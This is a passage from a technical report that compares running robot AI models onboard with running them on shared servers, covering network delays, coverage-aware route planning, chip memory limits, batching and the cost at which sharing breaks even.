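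A limit on late replies can also be too strict. On a network as variable as the crowded Wi-Fi in Pohland and colleagues' test, a robot that gave up on any reply 50 ms late would keep interrupting its work.

Once the robot stops waiting for the server, it needs something safe to do. *Edge-Native Embodied Intelligence for Action-Aware Wireless Edge Networks* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it slow down, hover if it is a drone, or switch to a more cautious local model. A manufacturer can also make the robot stop whenever it loses contact, to keep control over it. Collision avoidance is a good candidate for running onboard because it has to work during an outage and needs little memory. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, it succeeded every time on the Orin AGX.

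The robot can also query a server less often. In Wang and colleagues' design, a small onboard model handles familiar situations and estimates its own uncertainty. It queries a server only when that uncertainty passes a threshold and could affect the robot's next action. If the same kind of failure recurs, the server generates training data for it and sends the robot a small update, so that the onboard model can handle it without the server next time.

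Such a robot sends less data and keeps working through more outages, but the scheme can fail in two ways. The onboard model may be wrong with high confidence, so the robot never requests help. The model's confidence may also drop where the robot has no signal.

### Planning routes around poor coverage

A mobile robot has some control over the second problem, because it can choose where to be when it contacts the server. Liu and colleagues worked out how to do this for a robot that gets its route from a cloud model one waypoint at a time, each 5 to 6 metres ahead. If the robot reaches a waypoint before receiving the next one, it has to stop and wait, possibly in a corridor where it can't send a request at all.

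The software first estimates how long an answer will take:

time needed = upload + cloud computing + download + safety margin

Upload time depends heavily on where the robot is. Signal strength is measured in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which −75 is stronger than −84. In Liu and colleagues' radio model, a 5-megabyte request takes less than 0.1 seconds to upload at −75 dBm and about 8.6 seconds at −84 dBm. The cloud model then takes about 6 more seconds. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot travels 1.4 metres while waiting for an answer at the stronger signal and 3.2 metres at the weaker one, where the answer arrives just within the 15-second limit.

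The software then uses a map of signal strength to choose where to send the request:

1. It considers points between the robot and its current waypoint that add no more than 4 seconds to the trip.
2. It rejects those with a signal weaker than −84 dBm.
3. It also rejects any point unless there is a place further on where the robot will have a signal once the answer is ready.
4. From the points that are left, it picks the one that adds the least travel.

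After sending the request, the robot heads for its waypoint again. Until the answer comes, it favours places with good coverage and avoids arriving too early. If the software finds no suitable point after several attempts, the robot sends its request from the next place with a good signal.

Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a signal map based on Wi-Fi measurements from a real building. They ran each method 55 times at each of three distances between waypoints. Their robot reached its goal in 52 of 55 runs at the shortest distance and in all 55 at the other two. A robot that stopped at every waypoint to request the next one succeeded in only 33% to 42% of runs. Requesting one every ten seconds raised the success rate to between 78% and 98% but took more requests.

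Much of the method's benefit came from choosing where to run the AI. Without that choice, but with the rest of the method unchanged, success fell to between 66% and 91%, and the share of requests that failed rose from less than 1% to between 14% and 19%.

Keeping the robot out of areas with weak signal altogether was a poor rule. One rival method allowed only routes where the signal stayed at or above −84 dBm. At the shortest distance between waypoints, the robot never reached the goal under this method, mostly because the cloud model had sent it to a waypoint in a weak area that no permitted route reached. A robot can cross a dead zone safely if it has sent its request beforehand and can collect the answer in time.

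The simulation was easier than a real building in some ways. The robot planned with the same signal map that the simulated network used, so its map was never wrong, whereas real coverage changes as people move about and other devices use the network. A stand-in for the cloud model always returned a sensible waypoint. The robot also moved very slowly. At 1 m/s, a leisurely walking pace, it would travel about 6 metres in the six seconds the cloud model takes, and would reach even the most distant waypoint before the next one arrived.

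## How large a model can a robot carry, and how fast is that changing?

A robot that carries its whole model never has to plan around network dead zones, but its computer's power draw, memory size and memory read speed limit how large the model can be. For most robot models on current chips, memory read speed is the tightest limit.

Nvidia's January 2026 datasheet lists two versions of the Jetson Thor, the 128 GB T5000 used in the tests described so far and the smaller T4000. Blackwell Ultra is a data center processor that Nvidia introduced in 2025.

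| | Jetson T4000 | Jetson T5000 | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Peak 4-bit calculations per second | 1,200 trillion | 2,070 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
| Maximum power | 70 W | 130 W | 1,400 W |

Blackwell Ultra can do about ten times as many calculations as the T5000 using about eleven times the power, so the two do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per watt. But Blackwell Ultra's memory is 29 times as fast.

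### Power and heat

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a 2.3 kWh battery that runs the company's newest humanoid for five hours at peak performance, which works out at 460 W for the whole robot. For the typical humanoid in the earlier example, with a 2 kWh battery and a body that draws 300 W, the battery life with Thor at its lowest power, Thor at full power and a Blackwell Ultra would be:

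2,000 Wh ÷ (300 W + 40 W) = 5.9 hours

2,000 Wh ÷ (300 W + 130 W) = 4.7 hours

2,000 Wh ÷ (300 W + 1,400 W) = 1.2 hours

So a humanoid can spare the power for a Thor, but not for a data center processor. Cooling would also be a problem, because nearly all the power a computer draws turns into heat, and a humanoid has to shed that heat from a torso that may also hold the battery. Nvidia cools its racks of Blackwell Ultras with liquid.

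A model runs more slowly when the robot's processor gets less power. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured one run of π0 on a Jetson Orin at 1.4 seconds with 50 W of power and 2.3 seconds with 30 W. Heat can also slow a model during a long shift, so a speed measured in the first minute may not last an hour. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what limits large models on robots, lists overheating among the main obstacles because a hot processor slows itself down.

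### Memory size

Each of a model's parameters takes up two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory. Grover and colleagues note that this nearly fills or exceeds the memory left on a mid-range board such as the Orin NX after loading the operating system and camera data.

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, so each parameter takes about 4.5 bits. At that size, Thor's 128 GB would hold about 227 billion parameters with nothing else in memory, compared with 64 billion at 16 bits. Thor therefore has plenty of room for most VLAs.

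Nvidia says that using NVFP4 instead of an 8-bit format often reduces accuracy by less than about 1%. It doesn't say whether that holds for robot tasks, where a small error in one movement can affect the next.

### Why memory speed matters more

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read all the model's parameters, or weights, from memory. So for a single answer:

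tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights

With Thor's memory speed rounded to 270 GB/s, and ignoring the scaling factors, the caps are:

| Model | Size of weights | Cap on Thor | Cap on Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 77 tokens/s | 2,286 tokens/s |
| 7 billion parameters, 16-bit | 14 GB | 19 tokens/s | 571 tokens/s |
| 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | 35 GB | 8 tokens/s | 229 tokens/s |

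Whether 8 tokens a second is enough depends on how much text the model has to generate. "Pick up the cup" is about four tokens, so a planning layer with 70 billion parameters could produce it in roughly half a second, plus the time to process the images. That would be fast enough for a subtask that lasts several seconds. But if the model first generated 300 tokens of reasoning, the robot would wait almost 40 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model.

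The formula also shows why older VLAs, which output movements as tokens, are poorly suited to robots. At one token per joint per step, two arms with 14 joints in total need 700 tokens for a 50-step chunk. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a version of π0 that output tokens would take 328 ms per chunk on a B100, about a hundred times as long as the real π0. For Thor, the formula gives about ten seconds to produce one second of movement.

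A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, avoids part of the limit by using only a few of its many small networks for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. In 4-bit form it fills 15 GB of memory, but the processor reads only about 1.5 GB per token, which raises the cap on Thor from 18 tokens a second to 180. Sparse models suit Thor because it has a lot of memory but reads it slowly.

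If a server batches requests from 32 robots, it can read the model's weights once and use them for all 32, so its total output rises almost 32-fold. A robot's onboard computer usually has only one answer to work on. At 16-bit precision, generating one token of that answer takes about one calculation for each byte the processor reads. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, a B100 could do 219 calculations in the time it takes to read a byte, and Thor could do nearly 1,500, so most of the computing capacity on Thor's datasheet goes unused when it runs a language model for one robot.

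VLAs like π0 waste less because they have a kind of batching built in. π0's vision and language part processes about 800 pieces of input in one pass and does 543 calculations per byte. The movement part processes all 50 steps of a chunk together and does about a tenth as many calculations per byte. Jiang and colleagues still find that every part of π0 waits for memory on Thor, while only the movement part does on the other processors they modelled.

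The same batching reduces the advantage of a sparse model. A few hundred pieces of input will together usually use most of the model's small networks, so the processor still has to read nearly all the weights.

### Larger VLAs on the same chips

To see how far VLAs could grow, Jiang and colleagues calculated how often hypothetical versions of π0 with larger components could run. They assumed 16-bit precision, ideal software and no network delay throughout.

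| Parameters | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19 runs/s | 32 runs/s | 314 runs/s |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 runs/s | 8 runs/s | 74 runs/s |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 runs/s | Does not fit | 40 runs/s |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | Does not fit | 9.6 runs/s |

Speed falls faster than model size grows. The 9.1-billion-parameter version is 3.4 times the size of π0 but runs about a fifth as often on Thor, partly because its movement part is five times as large as π0's and still has to run ten times for each chunk.

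The largest VLA a robot can use depends on how quickly it has to react. Interpolating between the first two rows gives about 4 or 5 billion parameters for a model that runs ten times a second on Thor. π0.7 runs only two or three times a second, and at that pace Thor might just be able to run a model with 13 to 17 billion parameters. But each answer would take close to half a second, and the robot's average reaction time would be about 0.7 seconds.

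A robot needs still more from its memory chips if its model uses earlier images. π0 uses only the current camera images, but Jiang and colleagues modelled a version that also keeps its internal record of earlier images and reads it on every run. With 100 past moments stored, Thor would slow from 19 runs a second to 8. With 1,000, which a robot recording ten moments a second would collect in under two minutes, Thor would complete 1.3 runs a second and a B100 nearly 12. Storing 10,000 would take 137 GB, more memory than Thor has.

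### Getting more from the same chip

With ordinary software, models run much slower than these ideal speeds. VLA-Perf predicts 53 ms for π0 on Thor, but Yang and colleagues measured 448 ms with unoptimised code in PyTorch, a standard toolkit. Better software could therefore make the model much faster without new hardware.

Yang and colleagues, whose system was previously called Jetson-PI, made three changes that leave the model itself untouched:

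1. The software works out the sequence of operations once and reuses it on every run. It can do this because a VLA's input is nearly always the same length.
2. Results that pass from one part of the model to another stay in the graphics processor's memory.
3. The ten passes that produce the movements become one long sequence, so the software launches it once instead of ten times.

For π0.5, these changes cut one run from 458 to 133 ms on Thor and from 1,421 to 271 ms on the Orin. A tuned Orin therefore runs the model faster than an untuned Thor, its successor. *VLA-HWBench* reports 73 ms for π0.5 on Thor, also at 16 bits, which suggests that Thor can run it in less than 133 ms.

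They then reduced how often the largest part of the model, which handles vision and language, has to run. A small added network, with 40 million parameters, predicts what that part would output after the robot's next few movements. The movement part works from this prediction, and the network also estimates how reliable the prediction is. If that estimate falls below a threshold, as it tends to when the robot grasps or places something, the vision and language part runs again on new images.

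With both sets of changes, the average time to produce new movements fell to 97 ms on the Orin and 61 ms on Thor. Yang and colleagues call this the reaction time, but it isn't the time the robot takes to respond to a surprise. On Thor, the movement part takes 49 ms and the rest of the model 84 ms, so an average of 61 ms implies that the robot looks at new images only about one time in seven:

49 ms + (1/7 × 84 ms) = 61 ms

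That is roughly once every 430 ms. If the cat knocks the cup over in between, the small network can't predict it.

The method still did well on a real task. In ten attempts at each step, a robot with an Orin picked up a piece of clothing 10 times, folded it 8 times and put it away 9 times. With the RTX 4090, which uses far more power, the robot succeeded 10, 7 and 10 times. On the Orin with simple asynchronous inference, it succeeded 6, 0 and 5 times. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 8 successes from 7, but the difference between 8 and 0 is too large to be chance.

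Quantisation can add to these gains, though it improves speed less than it reduces size. Cutting π0.5 from 16 bits to four shrinks its weights about 3.5-fold, but made it only about 1.7 times as fast on Thor in *VLA-HWBench*.

Distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a slower one, can save more. Grover and colleagues cite OneDP, which cut a movement-generating model's many passes to one and raised its speed from about 1.5 to more than 60 runs a second. π0 has less to gain because its movement part takes only half its running time on Thor. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, cutting its ten passes to one would shorten a run from 53 to 29 ms.

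A chip this fast could run a planner as well. π0.5 takes 133 ms per run, so running it three times a second would occupy Thor 40% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter planner in 4-bit form could use the rest to produce up to about 46 tokens a second. Running both models at once would gain little, because they would compete for access to the same memory. Yang and colleagues found this problem even within a single VLA. On a Jetson, its language and movement parts slow each other down because both need memory, whereas on an RTX 4090 they can usefully run side by side because one needs arithmetic and the other needs memory. Grover and colleagues add that camera data passes through the same memory, so a burst of images can delay a model at a bad moment.

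### Slow growth in memory speed

Nvidia advertises Thor as having over 7.5 times the computing power of the AGX Orin, which came out in 2022. Part of that increase comes from counting 4-bit calculations on Thor but 8-bit ones on the Orin. Memory has improved less, according to Nvidia's comparison of its developer kits.

| | Memory | Memory speed | Width of the memory connection |
|---|---|---|---|
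| Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 128 bits |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 256 bits |
| Thor (T5000) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 256 bits |

Memory capacity doubled from the AGX Orin to Thor, but memory bandwidth rose by only a third. Bandwidth has grown by about 10% a year since the 2018 AGX Xavier, which had 137 GB/s. Another increase of a third would raise the maximum speed of a 70-billion-parameter model from 8 tokens a second to 10.

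Memory speed is growing faster in data center chips than in robot chips. The H100, from the same year as the AGX Orin, reads memory at 3,350 GB/s, about 16 times as fast as the Orin. Rubin, which Nvidia now sells, reaches 19,200 GB/s, 70 times as fast as Thor.

Most of that gap comes from the number of data wires between the processor and its memory. Thor has 256 and Blackwell Ultra has 8,192, and each wire carries data at about the same rate in both. Fitting in that many wires requires stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. A company could in principle build a robot chip that way, but this kind of memory is expensive and in short supply.

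Switching suppliers doesn't remove the limit. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for laptops and small desktops, also has up to 128 GB of memory on a 256-bit connection, read at 256 GB/s. The Chinese company D-Robotics rates its RDK S100 robot board at 80 trillion operations a second, close to the Orin Nano's 67 trillion and far below Thor's rating.

A robot with a large enough battery can carry a separate graphics card. The developer kit for IGX Thor, Nvidia's industrial version, pairs the chip with a card that has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 1,792 GB/s. That would raise the cap for the 70-billion-parameter model to 51 tokens a second. But the card can draw 300 W, as much as the body uses in the humanoid example, so it would be easier to fit in a forklift than in a humanoid.

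### How far small models lag behind the frontier

Small models are improving along with the chips that run them. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best language models of any size with the best that fit on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. The small models performed as well as the leading models had 6 to 12 months earlier.

That is still the most direct estimate for a single device, though the real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* gives a sense of the size of this effect. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*,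 a forecast for home computers, adds 6 to 12 months to the lag for performance in real use. Epoch AI's newer figure, an average lag of four months since January 2026, covers open-weight models of any size, including many far too large for a robot.

Smaller devices lag further behind. *Pocket Power* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that it took 23 months for a model on a phone to match GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. The comparison relies on one coding test, so it is only a rough guide.

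For a robot's planning layer, one to two years is a reasonable estimate if the robot can wait for answers. Thor has four times as much memory as an RTX 5090, so it can hold any model that fits on the card, but it reads memory less than a sixth as fast. Many of the small models that score well in Epoch AI's comparison also reason at length before they answer. A model with 32 billion parameters in 4-bit form would take at least 45 seconds to generate 5,000 tokens of reasoning on the RTX 5090 and five minutes on Thor. The sparse Qwen3 model would need about 28 seconds on Thor. A small planner may eventually match today's best models on an exam but still be too slow to help a robot in the middle of a task.

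The estimate does not apply to the action layer. Epoch AI's tests include graduate-level science questions, and nobody has shown that progress on those predicts how well a robot grips a wet cup. The lag is also much smaller, because leading VLAs such as π0.5 are already small enough to run on Thor, so a robot can often carry the best available model.

### Robot models may grow too

VLAs may be small partly because their developers want them to run quickly. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that larger ones complete tasks more accurately. If that continues, developers with access to data center chips will have a reason to build models that no robot can carry. The 81-billion-parameter version of π0 would be an example, since at 16 bits it doesn't fit on Thor. In 4-bit form it would take about 46 GB. The vision and language parts make up about 39 GB of that, and reading them once would take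 about 145 ms before the ten passes of the movement part began.

World action models are already too demanding for robots' onboard computers. DreamZero's weights take up only 28 GB at 16 bits, but in tests by Pohland and colleagues, the model nearly filled Thor's memory and ran at a twelfth of the speed needed to keep a robot moving.

Faster chips may close that gap sooner than the slow growth in memory speed suggests. An A100 reads memory more than seven times as fast as Thor but ran DreamZero only three times as fast, which suggests that the model's speed depends more on arithmetic than on memory. Grover and colleagues make the same point about models that generate their output over many passes. Arithmetic speed is also what improved most from the Orin to Thor. Distillation could reduce the number of passes, and models like Fast-WAM skip generating video.

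A future robot chip could therefore probably run a model like today's DreamZero in real time, but it might not run the best world action model of its own day. RT-1 had 35 million parameters in 2022, and DreamZero has 400 times as many, but the memory speed of Nvidia's best robot computer rose by only a third over roughly the same period.

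## Is it cheaper to put a chip in every robot or to share servers?

Even if a model fits on a Thor, a robot maker may choose to run it on a server that many robots share, because sharing can be cheaper. Over a robot's working life, the two options cost:

onboard cost per robot = module + extra electricity + extra battery

shared cost per robot = (server + power + staff + spare capacity) ÷ robots served + radio link

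A server's graphics processor (GPU) costs several times as much as a robot's onboard module, so which option is cheaper depends mostly on how many robots one GPU can serve.

### Sharing a GPU between VLAs

A VLA working for one robot leaves much of a server GPU idle, because the part that generates movement mostly waits for data from memory. Batching requests from several robots uses that spare capacity. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026), a Huawei study, timed π0.5 on an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. One robot's chunk took 160 ms, a batch of eight took 249 ms and a batch of 64 took 1.03 seconds.

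So the GPU produces five times as many chunks per second in batches of eight as it does one at a time, and ten times as many in batches of 64. Chiam and colleagues expect a VLA's output to grow almost in proportion to batch size, which looks too optimistic. The vision and language part probably limits the gain, because it keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fairly busy even when serving one robot.

Batching also makes each robot wait longer. He counted how many robots an H800 could serve if they ran out of actions in no more than 1% of control steps, with five steps per chunk and no network delay:

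| Time one chunk lasts | Robots per H800 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 8 |
| 1 s | At least 32 |

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Chanpaisit and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that makes the comparison with onboard chips fairer. At least 98% of answers had to arrive before a Thor limited to 70 W would have finished the same work, which takes 156 ms for π0. The paper's system, Robion, runs the vision and language part of the model for some robots while it runs the movement part for others, and it reserves some of the GPU for the movement part so that this part never has to queue. With simulated robots on Wi-Fi 7, one RTX 6000 Pro, a high-end workstation card, could serve 27 robots that each requested a chunk once a second, 16 at two requests a second, or nine at four.

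X Square Robot, which already shares GPUs among hundreds of working robots, reports similar numbers in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026). When each robot had its own model instance, requests were in progress only 45% to 53% of the time, so about two robots could share a GPU by taking turns. By overlapping different stages of the robots' requests, the company served 24 robots running π0.5 from one GPU. It required only that the median response take less than 150 ms, so up to half of the responses could be slower.

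Sharing servers is harder when robots do different jobs. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (Bansal, He and colleagues, 2026) found that simple scheduling worked well for identical robots but not for robots that used up their action chunks at different rates. Better scheduling raised throughput by up to 18% in real-world tests. *MotionServe* (2026) describes a way to put many task-specific VLAs on one GPU. It coordinates the timing of each robot's image capture with the server's batches, which cut the average stall by 33% to 43%.

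### Seven robots on one B300

Video-predicting models gain almost nothing from batching. For a single robot, DreamZero processes thousands of pieces of video at once, enough to occupy all of a GPU's arithmetic units. A batch of two robots would take twice as long, so a server may as well handle them one after another.

Chiam and colleagues tested this on a B300, the server version of Blackwell Ultra, and found that it could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, under DreamZero's 1.6-second limit, and no robot missed a chunk.

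They assumed a round trip of 10 ms, which requires a server near the robots. They also generated the video in a single pass, without the retraining that DreamZero's developers use for this shortcut, and did not check how well robots would perform their tasks. If the model needs two passes, each run could take nearly twice as long, and a B300 would serve only three or four robots.

Chiam and colleagues also estimated how much chip production each option uses. Once about seven robots share a GPU, sharing takes less leading-edge silicon than putting a Thor in every robot. It takes less memory once about five share one. At seven robots per GPU, sharing DreamZero would save some memory but hardly any silicon.

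This comparison is biased against the server, because the Thor probably couldn't do the same job. By their figures, a B300 has about 14 times the computing power of a Thor, so each of the seven robots sharing it gets the equivalent of two Thors.

### A worked example

Chiam and colleagues compared the cost of one server with eight B300s to that of 56 Thors. Their conclusion is behind a paywall, but public prices are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a factory robot works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years, or 24,000 hours in total. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* also gives five years as the operating life of most of its robot modules.

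According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, a Thor T5000 has cost $4,999 since July 2026 in orders of at least 1,000. At full power it draws 100 W more than a 30 W relay. The example assumes that electricity costs 15 cents per kWh and batteries $300 per kWh, and that the robot needs an extra half a kWh of battery, replaced twice:

$4,999 module + $360 electricity + $450 batteries = $5,809 per robot

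For the shared option, Adamopoulos and colleagues put the price of an RTX 6000 Pro at about $16,000. Further assumptions are $8,000 for the card's share of the rest of the server, $6,600 for five years of electricity and $6,200 for staff, which brings the total to $36,800. Some GPUs also have to stand by in case others fail. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA*, Nvidia's design for robot factories, keep standby GPUs with the models already loaded. One standby for every seven working cards raises the cost per working card to about $42,000. With $500 per robot for the radio link, the break-even point is:

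$42,000 ÷ ($5,809 − $500) = 7.9 robots

So sharing is cheaper if each card serves at least eight robots. Adamopoulos and colleagues could serve 16 per card at two requests a second, and at that number sharing costs about $3,100 per robot.

The same method gives a much higher break-even point for the B300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* rates the chip at $3.00 an hour at the retail tier, using a model that includes the server, power, space and the cost of capital. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists higher rental prices, with November 2026 medians of $5.02 an hour for reserved B300s and $9.32 on demand. The rental rows below leave out staff and standby GPUs, and the on-demand row counts only the hours when the robots work.

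| Shared GPU | Five-year cost per working GPU | Robots needed to beat a T5000 | Robots served in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000 Pro, owned | $42,000 | 8 | 16, running π0 |
| B300, owned | $157,000 | 30 | 7, running DreamZero |
| B300, reserved | $220,000 | 42 | 7, running DreamZero |
| B300, on demand | $224,000 | 43 | 7, running DreamZero |

Running DreamZero on an owned B300 shared among robots would cost about $23,000 per robot, four times as much as a Thor. A buyer would pay that only for a model that the Thor couldn't run fast enough.

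For VLAs, Adamopoulos and colleagues claim a much larger saving. They divide the price of 20 Thor developer kits by the price of one card and conclude that sharing makes the hardware 6.8 times cheaper. This calculation leaves out the rest of the server, the spare capacity and the staff, and developer kits cost more than production modules.

A VLA doesn't need a T5000 either. The T4000 costs $2,999, reads memory just as fast and draws at most 70 W, the same power limit used in the Thor timings. Under the same assumptions, it would cost about $3,300 per robot. Sharing would then break even at 15 robots per card, almost exactly the number a card can serve if each robot sends two requests a second. At one request a second, sharing would cost about $2,100 per robot, and at four it would cost $5,200. For a factory whose robots run VLAs all day, the costs are close enough that staffing or the choice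 of module could determine which option is cheaper.

### When many robots work at once

The example assumes that all 16 robots work at the same time. If they don't, more robots can share the card:

robots per GPU = robots it can serve at once ÷ share working at the busiest moment

| Share working at the busiest moment | Robots per RTX 6000 Pro | Shared cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | $3,100 |
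| 50% | 32 | $1,800 |
| 25% | 64 | $1,200 |

Factories are near the top of the table because owners buy robots to keep them working. A home robot might work only three hours a day. If households' use were spread evenly over the day, an eighth of the robots would be working at any moment, and 128 could share a card. But if half of all households want their robot to clear the dishes after dinner, only 32 robots could share a card.

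A large fleet needs proportionally less spare server capacity than a small one because random variations in demand tend to average out. Suppose each robot works a quarter of the time, at random. In a fleet of 1,000, an average of 250 would be working, and the number would rarely exceed about 290. In a fleet of 20, the average would be five, but there could occasionally be as many as 11. A larger fleet doesn't help when demand rises because people keep the same schedule, such as when everyone eats at seven o'clock.

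An operator could share GPUs among homes in different time zones, but some robots would then be far from the server. Even an ordinary cloud connection reduces the number of robots a GPU can serve. Adamopoulos and colleagues found that with 24 robots per VLA, the share of answers arriving on time was 18% to 24% lower from the cloud than from an on-site server. So home robots could share GPUs more cheaply than factory robots, but network delays would offset some of the savings from their idle hours.

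### Paying for a planner

A maker could also keep the action layer onboard and pay a cloud provider for each request to the planning layer. An opinion piece, The Next Web's *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already*, gives a simple formula for when those payments overtake the price of a chip:

break-even time = price of the chip ÷ (requests per hour × price per request)

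Assuming each request costs a tenth of a cent, two requests a second would cost $7.20 an hour, and the total would pass the price of a T5000 after about 700 hours. At one request every 30 seconds, reaching that total would take about 42,000 hours, longer than the robot in the example would last.

But requests to a planner can cost much more than that if the model rereads a long history each time. He had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plan 80 simulated tabletop tasks, with π0.5 as one of its available tools. The median task involved only about 20 seconds of robot movement but took 19 requests and 1.3 million input tokens, because each request included everything that had happened so far.

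A server can avoid most of this work by storing its processed version of each robot's history, if it has enough memory. In a replay of the requests on four H800s with a smaller model of 27 billion parameters, the server answered about 2.4 requests a second with 20 robots. With 32, the histories no longer fitted in memory, so the server kept discarding and recomputing them, and its output fell to 0.6 requests a second. Limiting the number of active robots restored it to about 2.2. Twenty robots on four GPUs is five per GPU, fewer than the seven in the DreamZero test. A planner that keeps each robot's full history can therefore be more expensive to share than the model that moves the robot.

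### Memory, factories and margins

Before the July 2026 price increase, the T5000 cost $2,999, and 13 robots would have had to share an RTX 6000 Pro to break even, instead of eight. Nvidia did not explain the increase, but Notebookcheck reports that observers suspect memory prices. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for LPDDR5, the family of memory that Thor uses, had more than tripled since early 2025. At the $8 per gigabyte that SemiAnalysis estimates Nvidia paid in early 2026, the T5000's 128 GB of memory would cost about $1,000.

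Data centers are competing for the same memory. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers contains 54 terabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware, or about as much as 420 T5000s. The shortage has also led Nvidia to end four older module families sooner than planned, as CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports.

Servers are becoming more expensive too, so the shortage doesn't clearly favour sharing them. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027.

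Robot makers can also buy modules with less memory. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the T3000, which has 32 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth as the T5000. Nvidia expects to start selling it in early 2027 and says it runs VLAs and similar models about as well as the T5000. If Chiam and colleagues' memory estimate scales with the size of the module, each server GPU would have to support about 20 robots, not five, to use less memory than putting a T3000 in every robot.

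Chip-making capacity could become a constraint later. Samsung made the Orin's chip, but TSMC makes Thor's with the same process as Blackwell's, so Thor and Blackwell now compete for the same production lines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is in the mid-to-high 70s percent for a Blackwell data center GPU and the mid-60s for a Jetson. Nvidia therefore has a reason to put data centers first when capacity is short.

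For now, robots need too few chips to strain the supply much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a million robot chips in 2030 would take about 10,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. They consider this negligible next to data center demand and expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year. Memory supply is the more immediate problem.

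### The cost of the rest of the robot

The chip's price may hardly matter if the robot's motors, gears and sensors cost far more. Chiam and colleagues themselves expect most of the money to go into robots and the factories that build them, not computing. A T5000 costs about $5,000, which is a fifth of the price of the $25,000 Stretch 3 robot and would be 5% of the price of a $100,000 humanoid.

For an expensive robot, how much work it does matters more than the price of its chip. When X Square Robot delayed each set of actions by 200 ms, its robots handled 29.6% fewer parcels. On a $25,000 robot, losing that much output wastes about $7,400 of the purchase price, more than a T5000 costs. A slow connection can therefore cancel any saving from sharing servers.

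A better model could justify an expensive server in the same way. Running DreamZero on a shared server would cost about $17,000 more per robot than installing a T5000, so a $100,000 robot would have to do about 16% more work to cover the difference.

The chip's price matters most for cheap robots. Adding a T4000 to a $2,000 TurtleBot 4 would more than double its upfront price, whereas a maker could pay for a shared server gradually from customers' subscriptions.

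## What are robot makers choosing, and what do they gain from it?

Robot makers have made different choices about where to run their models, and cost alone doesn't settle which choice is best. Figure runs its model on the robot, Physical Intelligence mostly controls robots from data centers, and Google offers both options. Much of the difference comes from what each company sells.

### Where the leading systems run

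Figure builds humanoids and the models that control them. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, the first version of its Helix model ran entirely on low-power graphics processors inside the robot. Chiam and colleagues still described Helix as fully onboard in September 2026, but they wrote just before Figure released Helix 2.5, so their description may not cover it.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a three-layer system that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, a four-minute task, without human help. System 2, the planning layer, interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a set of internal numbers to System 1. System 1 combines them with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets new joint targets 200 times a second. System 0, a network with only 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Planning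 tolerates delay, so Figure could probably move System 2 to a server, and keeping it onboard looks like a choice rather than a technical necessity.

Physical Intelligence makes models for other companies' robots. Its π0.7 runs on a single H100 away from the robot, according to Chiam and colleagues. *The Cloud Ate the Robot*, a blog post from April 2026, quotes co-founder Quan Vuong as saying that the model runs in a data center for "almost all of the robot evaluations" at the company, including making coffee and folding laundry. The company also has a local setup. Modal, which rents it cloud processors, describes robots that download a model and run it on their own graphics processors.

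In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began selling access to its newest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload recordings of their robots, train a model further on those recordings using the company's computers, and run the result through a hosted service. Most of the robots in the announcement, at sites from Japan to Switzerland, used this service. Customers who want a local model can use an older one. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 in February 2025, and Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* gives instructions for running its successor onboard.

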